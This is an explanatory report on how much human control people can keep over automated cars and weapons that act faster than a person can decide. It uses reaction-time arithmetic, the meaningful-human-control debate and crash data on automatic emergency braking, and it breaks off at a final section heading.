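# Human control of autonomous vehicles and weapons when there is no time for a human decision

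## What does it mean for a human to control an automated car or weapon?

Human control of an automated vehicle or weapon is the influence people have over what the machine does. They can exercise it while the machine is acting, by approving its actions, steering it or stopping it, or earlier, by designing it, setting limits on it and deciding where to switch it on. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much of this influence people should keep, especially over machines that act before anyone could approve or stop them.

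The standard examples of machines that act without a human decision are automatic emergency braking (AEB) and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships. AEB applies a car's brakes when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not braked enough. The Phalanx fires at incoming missiles, and in its automatic mode no sailor approves the shot. People defend both by arguing that a machine must do the job because no human could understand the situation and decide before the car crashed or the missile struck. This report calls that argument the necessity claim.

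*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire by themselves under human supervision, for situations in which an attack may unfold too quickly for people to respond adequately. The United States made a weaker claim about three defensive systems, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks. It said that these systems hit incoming projectiles with much greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner could. That is a reason to prefer the machine, but it does not show that a gunner could not do the job at all.

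By 2026 the argument had spread beyond last-ditch defence. That April, the American military revised its doctrine for choosing targets and wrote that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until the human approves the particular action. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the human watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and no human can intervene in the particular action.

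In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) use two imaginary weapons to show how these definitions can be hard to tell apart when applied. A human sets the terms on which Weapon A will select and engage targets. The weapon then chooses a specific target, and nobody can override it. Weapon B works the same way, except that its operator has a very short time to veto the engagement. By the definitions, the human is out of the loop for A and on the loop for B. But if B's operator cannot use the veto in practice, the only difference is that B has a veto button. Using the veto can also require a difficult judgment. Suppose that B strays beyond its intended targets while fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon, which will not stop until it has destroyed its opponent. The operator then has almost no time to decide whether stopping B is worth the danger.

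Another problem with the labels is that they describe only one moment. The people behind Weapon A and Weapon B made the same choices beforehand about the kind of target, the sensors and the occasion, but the words "on" and "out of" don't reflect those choices. A British minister relied on such earlier decisions in the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). The minister said that some defensive systems could already run in an automatic mode, but that a person always set that mode's parameters.

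Ordinary soldiering has the same structure. Horowitz and Scharre describe a squad going into a building. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and the soldier who enters a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. The soldier is under as much time pressure as anyone supervising a machine, and yet few would say that the army has lost control of the raid, because much of the control lies in the two earlier decisions. (The soldier, of course, can still hold fire on seeing a child. A gun in automatic mode can do so only if someone has given it the means to recognise one.)

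In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2016) distrusts the vocabulary of control. He writes that the word "control" may make an engineer think of sensors and actuators working in real time, a lawyer of a principal granting authority to an agent, and the public of a runaway car. For this reason, the standards body SAE (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) avoided the word when it defined its levels of driving automation, and instead specified what the human and the system must each do. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver and must supervise constantly, even if the car steers and maintains its own speed. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a human must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4, the car can operate safely even if nobody responds, but only under the conditions it was built for. At Level 5, it can drive wherever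 a human could.

The levels of driving automation measure sustained driving, so a car whose only automation is emergency braking is at Level 0, the lowest level, even though it will brake without the driver's approval. A car can therefore have a low level of automation overall and still leave the human out of a particular decision.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the British Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors, and thought this would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. In March 2013 a minister nevertheless promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

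Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the law of weapons, found the promise of human control too vague to exclude any weapon. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in a minimal sense. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

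The paper mentions anti-missile guns on ships without condemning them. Defenders of these guns say they are lawful because the operator understands how the sensors work and controls where and for how long they are on. Article 36 complained that the ministry had given no guidance on how to set those limits so that the operator keeps control of each individual attack.

In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were shortening "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". The shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over some of its functions, or over each attack. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the UN talks that virtually all states now held that humans must keep control over the use of force, though some spoke of "judgment" or "intervention" and others added "effective" or "appropriate". States found it easier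 to agree on the phrase than on what it requires. Even "autonomous weapons" still has no agreed meaning, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

Two attempts to define "meaningful human control" are relevant when there is no time for a human decision. Horowitz and Scharre start with a case that the definition should exclude, in which a person in a room must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and a weapon fires at each press. The person fires the weapon every time but has no meaningful control over it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore require that operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully, and that designers have tested the weapon and trainers have prepared its users so that control is effective.

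Horowitz and Scharre also hold that no definition is practical if it forbids weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, had asked for full awareness of the target area and a means to abort any attack. They reply that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. Supervised defensive systems meet their definition, since people write the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and can turn it off. But this result depends heavily on their starting point. If a definition has to fit present practice, a ship's gun will satisfy it whatever its crew can do in the last few seconds. The argument shows which definition states are likely to adopt, but not whether the control is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the Patriot batteries that shot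 down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war as an example of an error for which it may be hard to hold any human responsible.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. For a machine faster than any person, the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-out could therefore provide some of the intervention. They still require a human to apply legal judgment to each attack, and the weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without an order. They concede that the law does not precisely define the limits of a single attack, so it is unclear whether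 a gun that shoots down six missiles in a minute needs one judgment or six.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for ICRAC, consider the most crucial issue to be the last interaction between a human and the weapon before it delivers force, and which powers the human alone should hold at that point. For a ship's gun in automatic mode, that interaction may be someone turning a switch some hours before the gun fires.

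### Why the United States speaks of judgment

American policy refers to human judgment rather than human control. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2018 the United States explained to other governments that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, approving its suggestions by reflex. It also argued that a machine can carry out a person's intentions better by taking control away from them. For example, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, pulls it clear and hands it back to the pilot. On this view, control is a useful means of obeying the law of war, not an end in itself. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, situations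 and even functions of the same weapon.

The aircraft example is a good one, and it also applies to emergency braking. Pilots do not want to hit the ground and drivers do not want to hit a lorry, so designers can safely assume what the human wants. It is seldom as clear whether an object is a lawful target. The point about reflexive approval is the same as the light-bulb case, and it supports adding "meaningful" to "control" at least as well as it supports dropping "control". The American wording is more flexible, but critics object to that flexibility because a standard with no fixed minimum is hard to breach.

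### Control in the moment and control beforehand

People can control an automated car or weapon in real time or in advance. Real-time control means approving, steering or stopping a particular action as it happens. Prior control means designing the system, limiting what it may do and deciding when and where to switch it on. Firlej and Taeihagh drew much the same distinction, between direct and indirect control, from American policy documents of 2012 to 2018. Direct control covers humans in the loop and on the loop, whether on the spot or at a distance: a "finger on the button" for weapons, "hands on the wheel" for cars. Indirect control, or control by design, consists of the testing, legal review and technical standards that give people grounds to trust the system. For cars, it could also include ethical rules for unavoidable crashes, which regulators had barely begun to write. Prior control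 is somewhat broader than indirect control because it also includes the commander's choice of when and where to use the system.

The Pentagon wanted more automation but still wrote a role for human judgment into its rules, whereas the Department of Transportation announced in 2018 that its rules would "no longer assume" that a driver is human or that there is a human on board. Among the states, Illinois and Connecticut required a driver in the seat, ready to take over. California allowed an empty seat if a remote operator monitored the car, and Florida did not require a human driver. Where safety drivers remained, officials mostly treated them as a temporary backup.

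A driver may have as little time before a crash as a gunner has before a missile hits, so speed cannot explain this contrast. Firlej and Taeihagh point to the public mood, which was fearful about weapons and hopeful about cars. The purpose of the machines seems at least as important. Regulators can judge a car by whether it fails less often than a human driver, because any harm it does is a failure. But a weapon may harm someone while working perfectly, and then somebody has to answer for the choice of victim. The contrast has since weakened. NDTV reported that the 2026 targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, although a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

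Smith compares automated vehicles and weapons by asking when machines should restrain people, rather than the reverse. Two road traffic treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. When automated functions arrived, states amended one of the treaties so that a driver who isn't steering still counts as able to control the car if they can override the system or switch it off. A system that meets international vehicle regulations doesn't have to offer either option.

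According to Smith, to "control" something can mean to commandeer it, with total authority, or merely to check it. Meaningful human control falls somewhere between the two. A human must do more to begin a lethal attack than fail to prevent it, but doesn't need to have the final say. A person and a machine could each hold a veto. Smith thinks people overrate human discretion here, and notes that most cars have no speed limiter or alcohol lock, though either could save many lives.

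A weapon that restrains a human's attack can behave the same way as one that starts its own. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into enemy radars. One can say that a human attacked the area and the weapon limited the attack to radars, or that a human launched a machine which then chose what to attack. Only the second description makes the human seem out of the loop, though both describe the same flight.

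### Three questions inside the necessity claim

Someone who says there was no time for a human may be answering any of three questions. One is whether a human can act in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) notes that a person on the loop needs enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls.

Another question is whether a human can judge well in that time. A sailor may be able to press a key within two seconds but know nothing about the approaching object except what the screen shows. A sailor who presses the key without judging has no more control than the person in the light bulb example. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and of operators who have lost track of the situation. For the same reason, Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human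 control of weapons systems*, compares levels of control with the psychology of human reasoning.

The remaining question is whether the machine has to act at all. Braking the car and defending the ship clearly seem necessary, because doing nothing means a crash or a hit. But a drone hunting for targets can usually fly on if nobody can assess what it has found. Even the driver and the ship's captain made earlier choices, when they had time to think, about how fast to drive and where to sail.

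## How can one tell whether there is time for a human to decide?

Whether a human can act in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. The time budget starts when a person or a sensor first detects an event clearly enough to respond to it, and ends at the last moment when a response still works. For something that gets closer at a steady speed:

*time available = detection distance ÷ closing speed − time the brake or interceptor needs to work*

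A human who has to approve, steer or stop the action uses up time in several ways:

*time needed = perceiving + judging + acting + communication delay + authorisation*

Real-time control is possible only if the time available exceeds the time needed. The time needed includes the time to perceive (notice that something is there), judge (work out what it is and choose what to do) and act (move a hand or a foot). It also includes any communication delay, which is the time a signal takes to reach the operator and come back, and any wait for authorisation from someone else. The communication delay is zero for a driver sitting in the car.

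Road engineers make the same comparison in metres. They want drivers to see far enough ahead to stop for a stationary object. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* explains that this distance is what the car covers while the driver reacts plus what it covers while braking.

### A pedestrian 20 metres ahead

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 20 m in front of a car on a dry road, where full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car will reach the pedestrian in 1.44 seconds. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 12 m. Braking must therefore begin within the first 8 m, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds. That is the whole time budget. (The time to subtract for the brakes is 0.87 seconds, half of what the car takes to stop, because a braking car averages half its initial speed.)

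A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 m before the brakes come on, so the car hits the pedestrian at full speed. A machine that needs 0.3 seconds stops the car in about 16 m. At 30 km/h, the time available before braking must start rises to 1.88 seconds, and the same driver stops in about 17 m.

| Speed | Time available | Driver who needs 1.5 s | Machine that needs 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
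| 30 km/h | 1.88 s | stops in 17 m | stops in 7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.11 s | hits at 30 km/h | stops in 11 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.57 s | hits at 50 km/h | stops in 16 m |
| 60 km/h | 0.16 s | hits at 60 km/h | hits at 22 km/h |

In this scene the driver can stop in time from speeds up to about 34 km/h, and the machine from speeds up to about 56 km/h. Between those speeds, only the machine can avoid a collision. Above about 56 km/h both hit the pedestrian, but the machine does so at a lower speed, which may still save a life. Whether a response works therefore depends on whether the aim is to avoid the collision or to make it less severe.

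The time available before braking must begin also depends on the road surface. If rain halves the deceleration, that time shrinks to 1.36 seconds at 30 km/h, and the driver no longer stops in time. At 50 km/h the braking distance alone is then 24 m, so the machine cannot stop in time either.

### How long people take to react

The driver's 1.5 seconds is long by laboratory standards. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults took 0.23 seconds on average, or 0.21 after a correction for delays in the screen and mouse. But they had practised, knew a target would appear every second or two, and had only one possible response.

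*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier measurements and reports that drivers take 0.45 seconds on average to process a hazard and choose a response. Moving the foot from one pedal to the other usually takes another 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. These figures assume that the driver is already looking at the hazard and driving manually; drivers who have left the steering to the car may need longer.

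*How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000), a review of many sets of measurements, concludes that expectation has the largest effect on how quickly drivers brake. Drivers take about 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to start braking when they fully expect a signal, about 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object that suddenly enters their path. Even a driver who expected the pedestrian would therefore brake too late at 50 km/h, which leaves 0.57 seconds to start braking, but would just manage to stop in time at 45 km/h, which leaves 0.82 seconds.

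These averages vary. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* gives a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object, well below Green's figure for a surprise. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) went further and argued that drivers have no fixed reaction time in an emergency. They analysed recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, and measured reaction time from when the driver could see the vehicle ahead growing by at least a fifth of its apparent size per second. At a steady closing speed, this means a collision is about five seconds away or less. In 142 cases, the driver had looked away, and the threat was already that urgent when they looked back. All but one of these drivers began to brake within a second, after an average of 0.42 seconds.

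Drivers who responded as quickly to the pedestrian would be within the budget at 50 km/h, but expecting this is probably too optimistic. The drivers in the study were following a vehicle they knew was there, whereas the pedestrian appears unexpectedly. They also took time to reach full braking, while the worked example assumes 8 m/s² from the first instant. The study does show that measured response times depend heavily on when timing starts. Drivers appear much slower when timed from the moment the brake lights ahead come on than from the moment the danger is obvious.

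### Choosing, checking and deliberating

People react more slowly when they have more responses to choose from. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) describes Hick's experiment, in which ten lamps corresponded to ten telegraph keys, one under each finger, and the participant pressed the key for whichever lamp lit up. According to the resulting rule, Hick's law, reaction time equals *a + b* log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of equally likely options and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the task. In Hick's results, *b* was about 0.2 seconds, so each doubling of the options adds about 0.2 seconds, and choosing among eight options takes about 0.4 seconds longer than choosing between two.

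Designers can reduce this delay. When people press whichever key vibrates under a finger, extra options add almost no time. Practice also reduces it, and in one experiment two months of practice cut the time added by each doubling of the options from 73 to 23 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues warn that it is unclear how well the law holds for tasks that involve complex decisions. The law covers cases in which the right response to each signal is already settled and the person only has to find it.

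An operator who has to identify something faces a different difficulty, because the signal itself is unclear. Psychologists often model such decisions as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. In the version set out by Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, the evidence *D* changes according to

*dD = v dt + σ dW*

where *v* is the rate at which evidence builds up and *σ dW* is random noise. An operator answers "hostile" when *D* reaches an upper boundary *a*, and "harmless" when it reaches −*a*. A careful operator sets the boundaries far apart, and a hurried one brings them closer together.

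This produces the speed-accuracy trade-off. In the simplest case, *v* and *σ* both equal 1 and the operator starts with no leaning either way. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵃ), and the average decision time is *a* × tanh(*a*). With *a* = 0.5, the operator is right 73% of the time after an average of 0.23 units of time. With *a* = 1, these figures are 88% and 0.76 units. With *a* = 2, they are 98% and 1.93 units, so going from 88% to 98% accuracy takes two and a half times as long.

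Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on traffic. In several comparisons, models in which people accumulate evidence before responding described the timing of responses better than a fixed delay did, but they did not consistently beat other kinds of model. The trade-off between speed and accuracy is much better established. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the evidence for it back to 1911 and finds it in insects, rodents and monkeys as well as people. It also describes a 1972 experiment in which people had to say quickly which of two rectangles was longer. When the difference was easy to see, they either answered accurately or guessed. An operator under a tight deadline may do the same, and an observer who sees only that the operator responded in time can't tell whether the response was a decision or a guess.

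People can choose quickly when the picture is clear and there are only two possible answers. In a laboratory task in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, people took between 0.55 and 0.62 seconds to respond correctly to an armed or unarmed target. Checking details takes far longer. In *Quantifying the predictability of visual scanpaths using active information storage* (2020), participants looked for the one difference between two images. Without a time limit, they always found it, taking 17 seconds on average. With a limit of 9 seconds, they found it in 65% of trials.

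Identifying objects on a radar screen takes a similar amount of time. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, asked volunteers to label moving objects as hostile or not. The volunteers clicked on each object, read its speed, altitude, origin and other details, and followed a decision tree. Each object took between 9 and 15 seconds. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would catch 87% of the hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6% of the harmless ones as hostile.

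Whether there is time to decide then depends heavily on the number of objects. In a simple model that fitted Kaza and colleagues' results fairly well, an operator spends 12 seconds on each object, and the computer labels whatever is left at random. The operator can therefore deal with ten objects in two minutes. If there are fifteen, the model implies that the share of harmless objects labelled hostile rises from about 5% to about 20%. A real system need not label unchecked objects at random, but someone has to decide what it does with them.

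More time doesn't help people who lack the skill. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail. In practice rounds with clear pictures and no time pressure, the cadets were right 77% of the time, while members of the public of similar age and education were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Uncertainty can also bias people's decisions. In a shooting task reported in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel were readier to shoot when the images were unclear, so they hit more enemies but also more friends.

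Deliberation means weighing whether and how to act once the facts are reasonably clear. The police officers in *Police Perfection* took an average of 22 seconds to understand a scenario and another 14 to decide what to do. The ICRC blog post *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* draws on Sharkey's distinction between deliberative reasoning and the automatic kind that people use for routine events. Automatic reasoning is fast because it ignores doubt and missing evidence. The faster a system works, the less likely its operator is to move from automatic to deliberative reasoning.

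As a rough guide, a second or two is enough to react to an obvious danger, ten or fifteen seconds may be enough to verify one object, and deliberation can easily take half a minute. These figures come from simplified tasks, and trained crews may well be faster. But anyone who says that a system leaves time for a human needs to specify whether that means time to react, to verify or to deliberate.

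### Who sets each term

Some parts of the inequality are fixed by nature, and an opponent controls others. The rest are chosen by people on the machine's own side, including engineers, commanders, drivers and the authorities who plan streets.

| Term | Nature | An adversary | A designer or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | fog, darkness, the horizon | flying low, hiding | sensors, street layout |
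| Closing speed | – | speed of the attack | own speed, speed limits |
| Time for the brake or interceptor to work | road friction | evasive manoeuvres | tyres, brakes, choice of interceptor |
| Perceiving | human senses | camouflage | alarms, displays |
| Judging | human attention | decoys | training, number of options, objects per operator |
| Acting | nerves and muscles | – | size and position of the controls |
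| Communication delay | speed of light | jamming | type of link, location of the operator |
| Authorisation | – | – | chain of command, standing orders |

In the pedestrian example, people chose almost everything except the friction of the dry road and the lower limit on human reaction time. The driver chose the speed, within a limit set by an authority, and the pedestrian may be visible from only 20 m away because someone allowed parking beside the crossing. If the driver could see the pedestrian from 40 m away, the budget at 50 km/h would be about 2 seconds, and the driver who needs 1.5 seconds would stop with 7 m to spare. Clearing the view would therefore work as well as slowing the car.

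Speed has an especially strong effect because it counts twice. A faster car reaches the pedestrian sooner and also needs longer to brake.

An adversary can take away options that a road planner would have. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* describes an experiment in which suspects pointing a gun at the ground needed 0.36 seconds on average to raise it and fire at a police officer. The officer, already aiming at the suspect, needed 0.38 seconds to fire back. Training to shoot faster is unlikely to help the officer much, since the suspect decides when to start, but the officer can still choose beforehand where to stand and whether to take cover. A warship's crew is in a similar position when an attacker has chosen the missile's speed. According to the ICRC blog post, defensive guns such as the Phalanx complete their whole response within seconds.

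Designers can influence even the terms that depend on the human body. According to the human-factors site Visual Expert, strong emotion speeds up large movements but impairs fine ones. A large emergency stop button therefore suits a frightened operator better than a touchscreen menu.

People alone decide how authorisation works, and it can take longer than all the other steps combined. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American commanders in the war against Iran used AI tools to get targeting information in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. This could give a commander more time to judge each target. But it also allowed American forces to attack thousands of targets in a short period, and any saved time used for more attacks is no longer available for judging each one.

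### Why the average person is the wrong test

People differ in how quickly they can decide, so the inequality can give different answers for different people. An average time is therefore not enough to show that no human could do a job, because one has to show that even the quickest suitable person would fail. It is also not enough to justify making someone responsible for supervising a machine, which requires showing that nearly everyone who might hold the post would succeed.

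Suppose drivers' reaction times in the pedestrian example follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 seconds and an illustrative standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. At 34 km/h, where drivers have 1.5 seconds to react, half hit the pedestrian. At 30 km/h, where the average driver stops with 3 m to spare, about one in six still does. The car would have to travel at about 25 km/h to reduce that to one in a hundred.

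Highway designers allow for some of this spread. Green reports reaction-time norms of 2.5 seconds in the United States and 2.0 in Europe, both longer than the average reaction times to a surprise. With 2.5 seconds, the safe speed in the pedestrian example is again about 25 km/h. But Green criticises these norms because a single figure cannot account for how much the driver expects the hazard.

Selecting operators by age would remove little of the variation in reaction times. In the button-pressing test, Woods and colleagues found that people slowed by only 0.55 milliseconds per year of age, or about 0.02 seconds over forty years. *The Tölz Temporal Topography Study* found that age explained less than 3% of the variation in reaction times to lights. A person's reaction time also varies from one attempt to the next, and in Woods and colleagues' data this variation was larger than the difference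 between one person's average and another's. Choosing quick people would therefore not guarantee a quick response each time.

Decision times vary more when the task demands more thought. The officers in *Police Perfection* took 14 seconds on average to make a decision, but individual times ranged from 2.6 to 93 seconds. A system that allowed only the average time would have cut off the slowest decision more than a minute early.

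## Why does emergency braking act without asking the driver?

Automatic emergency braking does not ask for approval because, by the time it brakes, the driver would not have time to answer. In the example of the pedestrian 20 m ahead, a car at 50 km/h had 0.57 seconds to start braking. But engineers partly choose how late the system acts. A car at that speed that detects a stationary queue 100 m ahead has seven seconds before reaching it, which is enough to slow down gently. Engineers instead leave the driver to deal with the queue for most of that time, and the system brakes only if the driver has not.

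### From sensor to brake

The system uses a camera behind the windscreen, a radar at the front of the car, or both. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, while a camera is better at distinguishing a pedestrian from a signpost. Software tracks each object across successive measurements to estimate its motion and ignore momentary reflections. If the object's expected path crosses the car's, the software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. For a car at 50 km/h, a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead is 2.9 seconds away.

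In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) distinguishes three functions that may follow. The car first warns the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. If the driver does not respond, the car applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds force. Many systems also brake lightly before they brake fully. This takes off some speed, gives the driver a jolt that is harder to miss than a warning light, and does little harm if the alarm is false.

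UN Regulation 152, which applies to new cars in Europe and Japan among other places, generally requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. On a dry road, a car at 50 km/h has to start braking 0.87 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, so the warning might come 1.67 seconds before impact. A driver who fully expected the warning could brake just before the system did, but a surprised driver would still be reacting when the brakes came on. If a hazard appears too suddenly for an early warning, the warning may come when the braking starts.

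The UN rule also requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, for example by flooring the accelerator. In principle this puts the driver on the loop. But a car braking fully from 50 km/h stops in 1.7 seconds, so a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to a false alarm would interrupt the braking only after the car had slowed to about 7 km/h.

### Why it waits until late

Early braking would often interrupt something the driver meant to do. A driver who comes up fast behind a slow lorry may be about to change lanes, and at high speed the driver can still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop before hitting it.

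To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle on a dry road, a car travelling at 50 km/h must start braking at least 0.87 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. This minimum is proportional to speed, so at 100 km/h it is 1.74 seconds. The minimum for swerving hardly depends on speed. A car that has to move 2 m sideways, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², needs √(2 × 2 ÷ 5) = 0.89 seconds.

At 50 km/h, the system can therefore stop in time even if it waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. At 100 km/h, it has to start braking 0.85 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve, so it will sometimes brake when the driver had the situation under control. If it waits until that last chance has passed, the car will hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

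Pedestrians are hard to predict even at city speeds. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 1.2 m in 0.87 seconds. When a car at 50 km/h has to start braking, a pedestrian about to step in front of it may still be more than a metre outside its path and could stop within a step or two, as people often do at kerbs.

Waiting also gives the software more measurements, so it has to trade speed against accuracy, as a human operator does. It must be very accurate because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose a car passes 100 parked cars, signs and people per kilometre and covers 15,000 km a year. If the software mistook only one in a million of them for an imminent collision, the car would brake needlessly three times every two years, far more often than most drivers crash. Engineers can reduce false braking by requiring stronger evidence, but the system will then miss more real hazards or respond to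 them later. Only better sensors and software can reduce both kinds of error at once.

### How many crashes it prevents

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

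The researchers did not know how far each vehicle had driven, so they estimated the vehicles' exposure to traffic from the number of times another driver hit them from behind, which AEB should not affect. They compared this with the number of times the vehicles ran into the back of another, which AEB should help to prevent. For every 100 times they were hit from behind, vehicles without AEB ran into the back of another vehicle about 76 times and vehicles with it about 32 times, a reduction of 58%. After PARTS allowed for differences in drivers, roads, weather and vehicle age, the reduction was 49%. It was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

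A second study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same data to estimate the effect at each level of injury severity. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Crashes counted | Reduction in running into the back of a vehicle | Reduction in hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), possible injuries or worse only |
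| Moderate injury or worse | 55% (54 to 57) | 8% (2 to 13) |
| Serious injury or death | 42% (36 to 47) | 10% (1.5 to 18) |

AEB's effect on rear-end crashes is large and precisely measured. PARTS suggests that it is smaller for the worst crashes because these often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. In the earlier study, AEB also prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark, in bad weather, on bends, and when the vehicle in front was a motorcycle, bus or large truck.

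The effect on pedestrian crashes is much smaller and less certain. The raw counts in the earlier study imply a reduction of about 26%, but the adjusted figure is only 9%, so the result depends heavily on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the braking system from the effects of other differences in newer cars. NHTSA's 2024 rule cites an older estimate of 25 to 27% from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

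Every vehicle with AEB in the PARTS studies also had a collision warning, so these figures include some crashes that drivers prevented by braking when they heard the warning. The researchers also knew only whether the factory had fitted AEB, not whether it was switched on.

Darkness matters most for pedestrians, because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, an analysis of 5,894 IIHS test runs, starts from the finding that pedestrian systems prevent crashes but show no safety benefit at night. PARTS did not find that the systems' effect varied with lighting, but its data included only about 4,200 pedestrian crashes involving vehicles with the system, so it could easily have missed a difference.

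Emergency braking has improved at night. AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove 2024 and 2025 models at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road. AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising* reports that the systems were effective 60% of the time at night, up from 0% in its 2019 tests. But Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reported that high-visibility clothing made some of them less likely to detect the dummy in the dark. The same clothing would probably help a human driver notice a pedestrian sooner.

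### Braking for nothing

In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that the trucks had braked with no obstacle in the road. Some had stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026), a report in the American trucking magazine Land Line. Truckers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends set off the brakes.

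The eighteen complaints show that this error can be dangerous, since a truck that stops on an open road may be hit from behind, which is the kind of crash AEB is meant to prevent. They cannot be used to estimate how often the error happens, because many drivers never file a complaint and the total distance driven is unknown.

The PARTS method is poorly suited to finding this harm. If false braking caused more drivers to rear-end cars with AEB, the comparison group would include more crashes, and AEB would look more effective than it is. PARTS cites studies based on actual mileage that support its choice of comparison group, so the distortion is probably small for cars. PARTS did not study heavy trucks.

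### What the rules demand

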